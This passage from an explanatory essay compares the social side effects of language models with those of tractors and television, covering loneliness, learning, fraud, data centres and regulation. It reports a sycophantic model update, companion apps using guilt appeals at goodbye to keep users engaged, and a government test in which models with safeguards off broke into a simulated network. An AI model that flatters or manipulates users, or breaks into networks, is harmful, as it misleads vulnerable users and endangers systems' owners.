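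The link with loneliness does not show that chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. Suppose 20 in every 100 young people are lonely, and 10 of those 20 use an AI companion, compared with 23 of the other 80. The total of 33 users matches Gallup's survey. About 30 percent of users are then lonely, compared with 15 percent of non-users, even though the chatbots in this example had no effect on anyone. Gallup's researchers say their findings cannot establish which causes the other, or whether something else explains both.

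*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were still heavily engaged had slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of that link. However, the study measured time with others in the same survey as well-being, so unhappiness may have led people to see less of their friends. Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later.

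Randomised trials avoid this problem, but their results differ. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 preprint, people who chatted with an AI companion every day for a week rated their loneliness about 8 points lower after a chat than before it, from an average of 37. This shows immediate relief, but loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant difference in social lives overall between people who talked to the companion app Replika for three weeks and people who played word games. In a four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants became less lonely but also socialised less. Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain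 both changes.

Most people use chatbots for practical tasks, and the most informative trial studied such users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to do so for one day, and installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person. Some described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

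This is plausible, but the result is fragile. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.30, three times as large as the one they found. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably excluded those who rely on it most, and everyone knew which group they were in. Zhao and colleagues also changed their main statistical method after registering the plan, although the original method gave similar estimates. Loneliness was still lower in the two-week group two weeks after the ban ended. By then, the ChatGPT records that participants shared showed no clear difference in use between the groups, so the trial may have changed some habits that have little to do with AI.

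### Learning and skill

People learn partly by struggling with problems, and a chatbot that supplies the answer removes the struggle. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 Americans 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57 percent of those three, compared with 74 percent for people who had never had the chatbot, and skipped nearly twice as many.

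Part of that gap came from the design. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak solvers from the group without AI, but equally weak solvers in the other group could pass with the chatbot's help. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they tested everyone beforehand instead. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and those who did solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to try hard once they lost access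 to the chatbot.

Several studies find the same pattern among students in real courses, who have more at stake. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises two. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did much better in practice but then worse than other students in an exam without it. A version that gave guidance instead of answers largely prevented the harm. In the second study, of 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students, homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after students took up AI. This study was not a randomised trial, so something else in the students' lives may have changed at the same time.

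An AI tutor built into university courses can also lower students' grades. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Sections with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course. Their students also participated much less in the online course system, perhaps because they asked the tutor instead. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was only weakly significant. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares this trial with another by the same researcher, which gave tentative evidence that a little mathematics practice with AI might help struggling middle school pupils.

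Results for adults also conflict. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), professional software engineers who learned an unfamiliar code library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish their work significantly faster. In a different trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on supervised tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had asked the assistant to write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

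How people use a language model therefore seems to matter more than whether they have one. This conclusion is tentative because almost every study that supports it let people choose how to use the model. There are also few studies. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies of school education that can establish cause and effect, up from 20 in March, and still calls the evidence sparse.

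Farmers who bought tractors forgot how to drive a team of horses, but this mattered little because they seldom needed the skill again. Losing skills by relying on language models matters more as long as checking the models' work takes expertise, as Frey argues it does.

### False text, fraud and hacking

Language models make fluent text almost free, whether or not it is true. Some of the false text is accidental, like the invented citations that a law firm filed in court. The low cost also encourages deliberate misuse. Suppose a fraudster spends ten minutes, or $1 of working time, writing a convincing personal message, and one recipient in 1,000 loses $500. Each message brings in 50 cents on average, so the fraud loses money. If a model writes the message for one cent, the fraud is profitable even if only one recipient in 40,000 falls for it. This calculation leaves out how banks, email filters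 and recipients respond. Recipients, for example, may come to trust unexpected messages less.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence on false text. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But the participants had agreed to these conversations, and most people can close a chat window or ignore a political message. Extra false text may also do less harm than its volume suggests, because people have limited time to read.

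Models have recently become much better at hacking. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The median cost for the later model was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows what a model could do for criminals, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed with one. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

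*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because both have peaceful and destructive uses. But nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while an AI model can be copied cheaply once its developer has released it for download. Fraud that already depends on language models is hard to measure because victims rarely know who or what wrote to them.

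### Electricity and data centres

Companies train and run language models in data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and often water for cooling. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the computing equipment in the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, could draw 946 megawatts, as much as nearly 800,000 average American homes at about 1.2 kilowatts each.

Whether a new data centre raises its neighbours' bills depends on what it costs to supply and how that cost is divided. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion a year and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, and so charges 10 cents for each. A data centre then needs another 5 billion. If supplying it costs $700 million a year and the utility spreads its costs over all customers, the price rises to 10.8 cents. If the utility has spare capacity and supplying the data centre costs only $300 million, the price falls to 9.2 cents. In the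 first case, a regulator could instead make the data centre pay the whole $700 million, which would keep everyone else's price at 10 cents.

On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in 10 states voted on 41 measures concerning data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to the news organisation Capital B.

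The votes on data centres are good evidence of opposition but weak evidence of harm. Places where residents were already angry were more likely to hold a vote, and many voters were judging projects that did not exist yet. Data centres also do much besides running language models, including storing files and streaming video. Still, the complaint has a real basis, because farmers who bought tractors had the use of them, whereas a data centre's neighbours bear its noise and its demands on the local grid while most of its users live elsewhere.

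### How these effects differ from earlier ones

The tractor's side effects mostly reached people through farm work, land and crop prices. Language models have reached people at home, including children, within a few years. Gallup released its figures on AI companions less than four years after ChatGPT came out.

A few companies also run the most popular models as a service and can change them for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. These companies can therefore spread a harm quickly and also stop one quickly, but they cannot recall models that people have already downloaded.

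A language model's effect on its users depends on what it writes. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, or to use no chatbot. After three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, although they spent as much time with others. The difference is small, but the two groups' chatbots differed only in how they responded to users' views.

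Users' preferences push companies toward the wrong style of chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 55 percent chose the agreeable one. An audit cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that five of six major companion apps went further, using tactics such as appeals to guilt when users said goodbye, and that these tactics kept people talking.

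Earlier technologies had similar social side effects. Cars moved families to the suburbs, and television is an even closer match to language models. About 9 percent of American homes had a television in 1950 and 87 percent in 1960, which is about as fast as chatbots are spreading now. Children watched it, a few networks decided what it showed, and its effects depended on the programmes. Many parents and teachers feared it would harm learning. In 2008 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared American cities that had received television at different times, and found that watching it before starting school had, if anything, slightly raised children's test scores as teenagers.

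The example of television is a good reason not to treat every early fear about chatbots as a forecast. But television showed the same programme to millions of people, so parents and critics could watch it too. A chatbot writes a different reply to each user in private, and can adapt it to what that user has just confided, so outsiders find it harder to notice when something goes wrong. Researchers can at least test the effects more easily than in the 1950s, because they can block a website for half of a group and leave it open to the rest.

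### How a loose analogy can mislead regulators

People who compare AI with older technologies often don't say which feature the two supposedly share. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, argue that this can lead governments to regulate the wrong thing. They propose that anyone making such a comparison should state where the technology acts, the principle by which it works there, and the mechanism that implements it.

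Qadri and colleagues distinguish language models from earlier tools for finding information. A library catalogue and a search engine use different mechanisms but work on the same principle, since both point to a source that the reader can then consult. A language model works on a different principle, producing an answer in which the separate sources are already blended together. A regulator who thinks of a chatbot as a better search engine might require it to add citations. Qadri and colleagues argue that this would not restore the lost connection to the sources, because the model did not get its answer by looking it up in the works it cites.

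They also separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. The printing press made it possible to produce thousands of identical copies, but it took translators and friendly princes to turn that into a split in the Church. The tractor also had both kinds of effect. Tractors need no hay, so land that had fed horses was bound to become available for other uses. The eviction of so many cotton tenants, however, depended on landlords and on how the federal government paid those landlords.

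Flattery, guilt-inducing goodbyes and the way a utility shares out the cost of a data centre are contingent effects of language models, because regulators can change them without changing how the models work. Qadri and colleagues count the loss of sources as structural. That seems too strong, because a model that searches the web and links to the pages it used lets readers check the answer, even if few of them do. Qadri and colleagues concede that the line between structural and contingent consequences is open to dispute.

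A regulator who treated chatbots like tractors could also make the mistake of relying on a single test. From 1920, Nebraska required each tractor model to be tested before it could be sold there, because farmers had complained of false claims about power. Testing each model once worked because tractors of the same model were much alike and stayed the same after the sale. A single test of a chatbot would go out of date with the company's next update. It could also miss the most important behaviour, which may appear only after weeks of conversation with a lonely fifteen-year-old.
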